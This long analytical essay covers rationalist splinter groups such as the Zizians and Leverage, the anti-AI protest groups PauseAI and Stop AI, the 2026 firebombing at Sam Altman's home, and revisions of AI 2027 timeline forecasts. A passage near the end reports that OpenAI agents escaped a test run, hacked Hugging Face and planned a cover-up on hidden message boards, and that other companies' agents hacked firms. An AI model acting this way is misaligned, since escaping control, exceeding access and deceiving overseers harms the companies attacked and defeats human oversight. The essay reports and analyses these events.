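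Hall's account of escalating conflict fits the attack on Lind better, with him as the opponent. Lind was the landlord, and the two sides had been fighting over rent and eviction. Members stood to lose their home. But apocalyptic belief isn't needed to explain a fight over housing. If someone later killed Lind to stop him from testifying, that motive is also common in ordinary crime.

Defectors and hostile relatives, who mattered so much at Jonestown, are largely missing from this case. The group has no known former members, so it had no defectors to campaign against it. Rita Zajko may once have been hostile, but her last known message was an apology. If her daughter took part in the killing, the family's estrangement probably mattered, but its cause is unclear. Rouse says he can't work out what led to the deaths.

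News coverage affected how outsiders treated the group, as Hall would expect. WHYY reports that a man in Maryland, James Broadwater, had given LaSota and Zajko until the next morning to move their trucks, but he called the police after talking with his wife. A trooper told him to search the internet for "Zizians". The trooper had just heard of an Associated Press article about the deaths, published the day before, and testified that the coverage made him more suspicious. It may also have made him more careful. The publicity led to three arrests without bloodshed, whereas at Jonestown it had helped bring on the deaths.

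### Other high-demand groups

Other high-demand groups, which ask for large sacrifices and control much of their members' lives, have also grown out of the rationalist community. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs and interviewed ten people connected with them or with similar groups. Some of the ten were Brennan's friends or former partners, so they were unusually frank but not a neutral sample.

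| Group | Leadership | What members did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benton House | No dominant leader reported | Learned to program and drive, played games, wrote | None |
| Leverage Research | Many small teams | Built a cryptocurrency in one team; analysed each other's minds in others | Panic attacks and psychological abuse in some teams |
| Black Lotus | Brent Dill | Ran a camp at the Burning Man festival; adopted Dill's theories | Alleged sexual abuse and coerced drug use |
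| Zizians | Disputed | Lived in boats and trucks; studied decision theory and the mind | Six linked deaths |

Benton House, a shared home for promising young rationalists, is the closest example of a group that had the same hopes but hurt nobody. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined. He told Brennan that he got out of bed by reminding himself that the "lightcone", meaning the whole future of the observable universe, depended on it. He learned to program there, and he now works as a programmer and donates to charities, including some in AI safety. Despite his vulnerability and his belief that so much depended partly on him, the house left him more capable and independent.

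Leverage Research was a larger organization whose researchers lived together and got food, transport, therapy and often romance from within the group. They developed Connection Theory, which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and used it on one another in sessions that could last six hours or more. Some came to believe that harmful mental processes could pass from mind to mind. They called these "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually, members had to work around one another's beliefs about magic even to decide who would fetch the groceries. The organization broke into factions that attacked one another with occult rituals. Although its members were isolated, grandiose and in bitter conflict, no killings have been reported.

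Dill taught the members of Black Lotus that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves. When a member objected to his behaviour, he asked several others for their opinions and sent only the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. After a few such conversations, it could seem that everyone was on his side. He also persuaded followers that he would do great things for the world once he stopped being depressed, so almost any sacrifice to help him seemed worthwhile. One former member said the camp was a joy when Dill was away, which suggests that much of the harm came from his personality.

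Brennan concludes from these cases that rationalist groups go wrong when they spend their time on long, tense conversations about psychology and one another, and do better when they work on something outside themselves. Programmers learn they made a mistake when their program won't run, but people who argue for ten hours about someone's hidden motives have no such test. The best evidence comes from Leverage, because its teams shared an employer and many beliefs but turned out differently. However, Leverage disliked firing people and moved those who were struggling from team to team, so some teams may have been troubled because of who ended up in them rather than how they spent their time.

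One interviewee thought that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. That could be true of bad workplaces and abusive relationships, which are common everywhere. The claim is hard to check for killings, because only one rationalist group has been linked to any and nobody has reliable figures for how many small rationalist groups there have been.

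### What the AI beliefs contributed

The dead were a landlord, a retirement-age couple, a border agent and two members of the group. None of them worked on AI. The Zizians' beliefs about AI therefore do not seem to have determined whom they fought, which sets these deaths apart from the 2026 attacks on AI companies.

AI did help bring these people together. LaSota went to California because of it, and the decision theory grew out of a research tradition that was partly about AI. AI may also have made them feel that their quarrels were hugely important. Someone who knew the group told Brennan that this kind of story makes small things seem very big, and big things the same size as small ones. A gunfight with the police could then feel like an argument over who washed the dishes. People in such a group might plausibly think this way, but the account comes from an outsider and doesn't show what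 anyone in Vermont was thinking.

Brennan also describes how someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone, but lacks the skills to do anything about it, may attach themselves to any project that promises to help. If they think only depression or procrastination keeps them from saving the world, they may submit to almost any treatment for it. This fits Leverage better than the Zizians, who included talented people. Borhanian had worked at Google and Bauckholt for a trading firm.

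Poverty matters for a similar reason: people with nowhere else to go find it hard to leave a group or even to argue. Most members of the groups that went wrong were in precarious positions because of mental illness, past abuse, unemployment or the cost of housing in the Bay Area. Many were transgender, and some of their families had cut them off. Poverty also led more directly to the Zizians' conflict with Lind, which was over rent. But Bauckholt could have afforded to live elsewhere, so poverty can't explain why everyone stayed.

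Thousands of rationalists have believed that AI might end the world, and many have been poor, isolated or on bad terms with their parents, without anyone dying. The Zizians shared all of these beliefs and circumstances, but they also had weapons, a theory that favoured escalation and growing legal troubles. Nobody can tell from a single case which of these factors were necessary for the outcome. The California and Vermont trials may establish who did what, and perhaps why.

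### Warnings, exclusion and their critics

After the 2019 protest, rationalist organizations kept LaSota and her friends at a distance. By early 2023, after three of the six deaths, people were using an anonymous website and LessWrong posts to warn others about the group by name. The warnings did not keep everyone away. Snyder was reading LaSota's blog at some point before his arrest, and Youngblut was only about 19 when the warnings appeared.

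Brennan worries that shunning a group can make it worse. People from Leverage had to defend or apologize for their work whenever they went to a rationalist party, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with anyone who might have questioned what they were doing. Brennan advises staying friends with someone who is drifting into a bad group, talking about ordinary things and not forcing them to defend the group. That seems sensible for a friend of a Leverage researcher, but it is much harder to ask of someone whose friend has joined people suspected of murder. By most accounts, the Zizians were also the ones who cut off their old friends.

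Rationalists could have publicly warned people who had not yet joined and still helped members through private friendships. For example, they could have barred LaSota from events while individuals kept writing to the people around her. Some may have tried this, but Brennan found that members tended to isolate themselves.

Other criticism concerns what the community promises newcomers. Brennan blames Yudkowsky's early essays for implying that anyone who learned to think well could join a small elite that would shape humanity's future. One interviewee said the first rationalists helped struggling members become independent, then stopped offering that help once they themselves had succeeded. Brennan isn't sure this is fair, since the community still supports many people and had failures from the beginning. But Brennan wants it to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job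 in AI safety, and to stop treating the lives of people who don't get one as pointless.

Brennan also recommends talking about "ethical injunctions", rules that a person should keep even when faced with a very good argument for breaking them, such as the rule against murder. Yudkowsky defended such rules in easily found essays in 2008, more than a decade before the first death. Such a rule is most useful to someone who adopts it before hearing the argument, and friends are more likely than an old essay to remind them of it at the right moment.

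## Campaigns to stop AI, and the threats and attacks of 2026

Unlike the Zizians, who cut themselves off from most people outside their circle, the main groups campaigning to stop AI recruit openly and forbid violence. Their protests have been tiny compared with the number of people who tell pollsters they fear AI. In April 2026 police arrested a man they accused of trying to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had used two of these groups' online forums.

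### PauseAI, Stop AI and the newer groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI training. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI", and its chapters in many places hold marches and lobby politicians. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a weekend event with members of the European Parliament, after which several volunteers met their own representatives. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, runs PauseAI US, a separate organization that vets its volunteers and prohibits violence and lawbreaking.

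Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI until they began pushing for civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reproduces a call to protest, apparently from Stop AI, demanding that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI and ban AGI permanently. Members have blocked office doors, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. In November 2025 a member of the group's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre.

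Stop AI formed through a schism in PauseAI, although its founders were pushed out. In Yudkowsky's account of evaporative cooling, the moderates leave first, but here the most confrontational members left. PauseAI probably became more cautious without them, while Stop AI started with few people who might restrain them.

Some newer groups have different concerns. Pull The Plug, a British group that also calls itself non-violent, campaigns on surveillance, misinformation, copyright and environmental damage from data centres. It wants the public to have more say over AI, a much weaker demand than a permanent ban. In San Francisco, activists have held rallies under the name Stop the AI Race.

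### How many people turn up

PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people marched through London on 28 February, and called it the largest protest yet specifically about AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gives an organizers' figure of up to 500 for what appears to be the same march. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen people at a September protest outside a technology conference. The largest reported turnout was on 21 November, when PauseAI supporters walked from the BBC to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts that crowd at around 1,000, though Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* says only "hundreds".

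| Date in 2026 | Place | Organizers or participants | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | 300 to 500 |
| Early March | OpenAI, San Francisco | A spontaneous protest over a military contract | About 36 |
| 17 September | Technology conference, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 24 |
| 19 November | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI and others | Just over 100 |
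| 21 November | London | PauseAI | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion, a climate group | Hundreds |

The protest at Anthropic's headquarters took place on the day the company's shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) describes worries ranging from a stock-market bubble to laboratories using models they can't control. Malen's *Photos* (2026) reports that the crowd wanted a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and build their own successors. One protester, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in September. In the afternoon, after most people had gone home, police arrested four demonstrators for blocking the front doors. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) identifies Reichstadter as one of them.

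### Why so few of the worried protest

In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If the San Francisco Bay Area's roughly six million adults worry at the national rate, 4.4 million of them share that concern, and roughly one in 44,000 of those came to Anthropic's offices on 19 November. Heavy rain that week and the Thursday date can't explain much of a gap this large.

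The economist Mancur Olson gave a general explanation in 1965. If a campaign prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including those who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to free ride. Suppose one extra protester lowers everybody's chance of dying by one in a billion. For someone who values their own life at $10 million, that benefit is worth one cent, which is less than the bus fare. An altruist has a stronger reason to attend, because the same change saves eight lives in expectation among eight billion people. But an altruist may still doubt that marching helps, or think that a donation would do more good.

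An experiment in Hong Kong supports Olson's reasoning. In 2016 Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some university students how many other students planned to join a pro-democracy march. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go. The march was a large annual event, though, and people may respond differently to a protest of two dozen, where hearing that more people are coming than expected could make the effort seem less hopeless.

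Campaigns face obstacles besides free riding. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema surveyed people in a Dutch town before and after a huge demonstration against nuclear missiles in The Hague in 1983. About three quarters sympathized with the movement. Roughly six in ten were sympathizers whom the campaign had reached, one in ten intended to go, and 4 percent went. The survey covered only about a hundred people, so the 4 percent were only a handful. Even so, a turnout of 4 percent in the Bay Area would have brought 240,000 people to Anthropic's offices.

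The campaigns against AI therefore lose far more people between sympathy and participation than the Dutch peace movement did. Some of the loss comes at the first step. The Dutch sympathizers agreed with the movement's aims, whereas somebody who is "somewhat concerned" about extinction may want only mild regulation, or trust the companies to manage the risk. The peace movement also had churches, unions and political parties to spread the word and hire buses, while PauseAI and Stop AI have had to build their networks from almost nothing.

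Such networks matter even more when taking part is dangerous. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied about 960 students accepted in 1964 for a project to register Black voters in Mississippi, where volunteers risked being beaten or killed. About a quarter withdrew. They held much the same views as the students who went, but had fewer friends going. Stop AI's regular meetings in bars in San Francisco and Berkeley could help create such friendships, which Way of the Future never did. But the meetings are a small source of recruits for a group that asks people to risk arrest.

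### The dispute over nonviolence in Stop AI

In November 2025 Stop AI announced it had expelled Kirchner. It said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, so it warned the police. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". He disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026, Goldman reports. There are no reports that he attacked anyone at OpenAI.

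This account comes from the group and from people who called the police, and Kirchner has not publicly responded to it. If it is accurate, he accepted violence while belonging to a group that met in public and explicitly banned violence. The rule did not prevent his radicalization, but it gave the other members a clear reason to expel him and warn others. The members of Leverage Research and Black Lotus had not agreed on any such rule.

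Stop AI now has five co-leaders and says it also removed Reichstadter in 2025. A year later he was blocking Anthropic's doors while Stop AI members held signs around the building, which shows that a small protest group can't easily stop someone from turning up after taking away his title.

### The attack on Altman's home

FBI agent Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. According to the complaint, at about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices, kerosene and a document.

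The document, which he allegedly wrote, said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. It listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. It also discussed "our impending extinction".

He faces two federal charges, over explosives and an unregistered weapon. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that San Francisco's district attorney also charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty. His public defender says he had acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

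The federal complaint does not link him to any organization, but he had posted in two campaign groups' online forums. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence, though OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) notes that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". He also joined Stop AI's forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and that he never posted there again.

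Both groups say he was never a member, and Elmore adds that he got no further in the process of joining PauseAI and held no official role. Both have an interest in playing down the connection, but their accounts are specific, and investigators could check them against the servers' records. Thirty-four messages in two years is also very little for someone trying to become part of an online community.

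Police considered whether someone else had helped him. Maxwell (2026) reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since she might have known nothing about his plans.

Both groups and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said in a statement carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's co-leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought it made nonviolent organizing more important, because organizing could "give people something other than violence to do". No study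 has tested whether joining a protest group makes an angry person less likely to attack someone, and Kirchner's case shows that it doesn't always work.

### What research on lone attackers suggests

In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert published a study of 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorist attacks alone or nearly alone. In 64 percent of the cases, the person had told friends or family what they intended to do, so other people often had a chance to intervene. Asking a forum whether it bans talk of violence is a much vaguer warning than telling someone about a plan.

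Emily Corner and Gill later found that about a third of the lone attackers had a history of mental illness, compared with about 3 percent of terrorists who belonged to groups. One reason may be that groups turn away recruits who seem unreliable. Journalists and courts also look more closely at the mental health of someone who acted alone, which could exaggerate the difference. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, that might explain why he acted when so many others with the same fears did not. His beliefs about AI could still have mattered, because people's delusions often draw on whatever is being discussed around them.

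Like Wessinger's work, these studies leave out comparable cases that never turned violent. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a survey that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But telling a pollster that violence can be justified is very different from preparing an attack. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal described a number of threats, which are weaker evidence of danger than attacks because most people who make threats never carry them out.

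### Whether radicals help or hurt the moderates

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in all, about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants read about a moderate group, and the researchers varied whether another group in the same movement used tactics such as damaging property. Those who read about the radical tactics supported the moderate group more, because it seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

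A survey on the effects of a real protest found a small change in the same direction. Markus Ostarek and colleagues questioned about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted a motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization, rose from 50.3 percent to 52.9 percent. However, Just Stop Oil did not attack anyone.

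Street violence in Barcelona reduced support for 15-M, a Spanish protest movement against austerity and corruption. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people who answered a survey before a riot with people who answered it afterward, and found that support was about 12 percentage points lower after the riot. The movement's firmest supporters hardly changed their minds, and most of the loss came from people who had been lukewarm or hostile.

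The difference may depend on whether the public can tell the moderates from the radicals. The experiments presented participants with two clearly separate groups, whereas people in Barcelona seem to have blamed the whole movement for the violence. This is a problem for PauseAI and Stop AI, whose names are so similar that journalists had to explain after the attack which was which. It also suggests that PauseAI's strict rules and public condemnations are worthwhile, because they help outsiders tell the groups apart.

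PauseAI's London marches grew between February and November despite the attack. But only the most committed supporters march, and in Barcelona violence put such supporters off least.

### Who gets the blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI doomers, blames the people who warn of extinction. She told Goldman that when prominent figures such as Yudkowsky insist that everyone will soon die, nobody should be surprised if someone is "driven to extreme action". She thinks such warnings can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She cites a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to take the threat of extinction seriously as an example of rhetoric that raises the stakes, but accepts that Elmore never advocates violence.

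Other researchers think the AI industry contributes to extremism by describing AI as inevitable and disruptive, which can make people desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, compares today's protesters to the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machines. He thinks it would be wrong to blame an attack on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI. He also distinguishes people who want regulation or a pause from extremists who want to destroy technology altogether, such as followers of the American bomber Theodore Kaczynski.

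In the Altman case, the evidence fits Weiss-Blatt's explanation better than the one about the industry. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he was thinking about extinction when he chose his target, and the complaint's summary does not mention anger about jobs or a sense that nothing could stop AI. But fear of extinction is a very poor predictor of violence. If the Quinnipiac poll is right, well over a hundred million American adults have some fear of extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. The warnings may have influenced whom he attacked without being the main reason he attacked anyone.

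The warnings also come from AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A rule against saying such things in public would have to apply to the companies too, and it would be a strange rule if the danger is real. A true warning can inspire violence as easily as a false one, so the attack is not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's view. People who give such warnings can still say plainly that violence is wrong and suggest lawful ways to act.

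### Companies watching the protesters

In September 2026, the magazine The American Prospect published *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), an investigation that drew on Anthropic's job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials there. According to the investigation, the company watches activists near its executives and protests near its property. It also reports that the company tries to predict incidents, which sometimes means reporting people to the police before any crime has occurred. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the company lists activism as a "global threat".

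Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment, but *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026) reports that the company denies the allegations. Other reports, such as Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), relied on the same investigation, so they are not independent evidence for the claims.

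AI companies have good reason to protect their staff after an attack whose alleged perpetrator carried a list of executives' addresses. But predicting who will attack is extremely hard because attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people use anti-AI forums and one of them will attack somebody. Suppose also a monitoring system identifies 64 percent of future attackers, a generous figure borrowed from Gill's study, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The system would flag about 100 harmless people and still miss the attacker more than a third of the time.

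If the company reported all of them to the police, activists could reasonably conclude that it was treating peaceful protest as a crime. Some might stop attending, and the cautious people who help restrain a group may be the first to leave. Stop AI also went to the police before any attack, but it did so because people who knew Kirchner had heard him renounce nonviolence. Such people may hesitate to come forward if they think doing so will put the whole group under surveillance.

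## What happens when forecasts about AI miss their dates

Many people who protest against AI or work on AI safety think little time is left. They base this partly on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as probabilities by year. The most famous recent example, the *AI 2027* scenario, described machines overtaking people in 2027. Its authors moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. To outsiders, this can look much like a religious group resetting its date for the end of the world.

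### Why one missed year settles little

Leland Jensen named the minute when nuclear war would begin, so anyone could soon see that he was wrong. AI timelines are seldom so easy to disprove. If a forecaster gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving each year, the most likely result in any one year is that it doesn't arrive, so a single year without AGI doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Each year that passes without the predicted event should lower your confidence in a fast timeline, but not to zero. Suppose the event has a 30 percent chance of happening each year under a fast hypothesis and a 3 percent chance under a slow one, and you start out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. The chance of an uneventful year is then 70 percent under the fast hypothesis and 97 percent under the slow one. After one such year, your belief in the fast hypothesis should fall from 50 percent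 to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.97), or 42 percent. After three, it should be 0.343/(0.343 + 0.913), or 27 percent.

Belief in the fast hypothesis can also recover. A later test result that was five times as likely under the fast hypothesis as under the slow one would raise the probability of the fast hypothesis from 27 to 65 percent.

This makes such forecasts hard to refute, which protects bad forecasters as well as good ones. In the example, the probability of the fast hypothesis would fall below 5 percent only after ten uneventful years. But a forecaster who is learning should at least lower the odds for the coming year. The overall chance of the event in the next year starts at 16.5 percent and should fall to about 14 percent after one uneventful year and 10 percent after three, unless other evidence raises it.

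A spread of probabilities also has more than one "predicted date". Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, and 10 percent in each of 2029 and 2030, with the rest later. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027. The median, the year by which the total chance reaches half, is 2030. Both dates accurately summarize the same belief, but a reader who hears 2027 in April and 2030 in November will think the forecaster has backed down.

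### What AI 2027 said

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company whose AI agents are unreliable in 2025 but then improve quickly at programming. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the last part of the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction" is April 2027, when the company has just built a superhuman coder. The company's AIs then speed up its research until it reaches superintelligence later that year. The story has two endings, a hopeful one and one in which AIs kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

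About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and Vice President JD Vance read the forecast. Yoshua Bengio recommended it while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, could also point to his record. In August 2021 he had correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports, though he also got many things wrong.

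The scenario showed the year its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the project, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. But Kokotajlo was less careful with the press. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column, quotes him as predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

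In November 2025 the AI 2027 team added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been the mode, or single most likely year. Kokotajlo had written in February 2025, before the scenario came out, that his median had moved to 2028. Without that record, the note would look suspicious because it appeared after progress had disappointed.

### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the forecasters' median dates for AGI back to 2018. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The table shows the forecasts from the publication of AI 2027 onward.

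| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models published with the scenario |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
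| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New estimates from programmers' productivity and company revenue |
| November 2026 | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, across the team | Same range | A report on the pace of research at Anthropic |

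METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the leading expert on AI doom had moved its predicted date later. The forecasters complained that these articles exaggerated the change by comparing the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one. They were right, but they admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently.

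A month later, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had predicted that the best AI would score 85 percent on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, but the group used the lower figure because that average gave a lot of weight to the many predictions about computing power. A critic at Second Thoughts questioned the 65 percent, and one of the forecasters replied that the score for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point.

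AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. The team now thought this length was doubling about every four months, down from its previous estimate of five and a half.

The biggest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put real progress five months ahead of the scenario. They now think an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. But the 1.7 figure combines two rough guesses, and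 METR said it would not be surprised if the overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

### What 2026 did to the claims of 2025

A July 2025 forum post, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, suggested rewriting the AI 2027 scenario as "AI 2030" if people agreed that the original was too aggressive. That October, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put the delay at about a month. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was more doubtful that autumn, answering "Actually making it work" when asked about the bottlenecks for coding agents.

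When forecasts appeared to miss, some people concluded that the danger had gone away. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, the president's adviser David Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He pointed out that no company's model had raced ahead by improving itself, and that the leading models were close together. He had a point about how close they were. *AI 2027* had given its leading company a lead of three to nine months, and its authors later put the real lead at zero to two months. But the scenario had placed the rapid takeoff in 2027, so the lack of one by August 2025 was not evidence against the scenario.

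The wider argument was weaker, because a slow year is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but hardly bears on whether people could control it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. Its title gives a condition but no date, which also means the warning can't be tested against a deadline.

Events in 2026 disproved the idea that progress had stalled. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of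 Google, had forecast this kind of progress in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The summer's incidents were closer to what the doomers had warned about. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test run, hacked the technology company Hugging Face, and planned a cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face case, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

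*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, also recounts these escapes. The escapes show that companies can lose control of their agents, which many people had dismissed as science fiction, but they can't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Nobody knows how to measure how close a takeover is, so Cotra's 50 percent is an impression.

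### Learning or rescue

If revisions are a way of learning, forecasters should say beforehand what would change their minds. The AI Futures team did this in February 2026. The first item on its list of things to watch was studies of how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's report was evidence of that kind. The team also gave figures for 2026, including $55 billion in annual revenue for the leading company. By September, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year.

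Other changes relied more on judgment. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to replace human programmers, from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He may well have been right, but there was no published rule for how impressive a model had to be, and a forecaster who wanted to defend a predicted date could make the same change.

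The milestones have also changed. The scenario used a "superhuman coder", the next model used an "automated coder", which is somewhat easier to achieve, and the November update used an AI researcher. The team publishes its definitions, but readers who don't check them may compare dates for different milestones.

The direction of the revisions is better evidence. A leader protecting a failed date only needs to move it later. These forecasters spent a year moving their dates later, then moved them earlier three times. After the last move, they could be embarrassed by the end of 2027, a risk they would not have faced for years if they had stayed with 2030.

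Movement in both directions can also mean that a forecaster is swayed by the latest news. Less than three months before METR's report, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent under even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. The team acknowledged this and published guesses about where the model had gone wrong. But a surprise that big counts against a model even when its forecast was too cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who shares the team's fears, thinks that people should have done much of this updating months earlier and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

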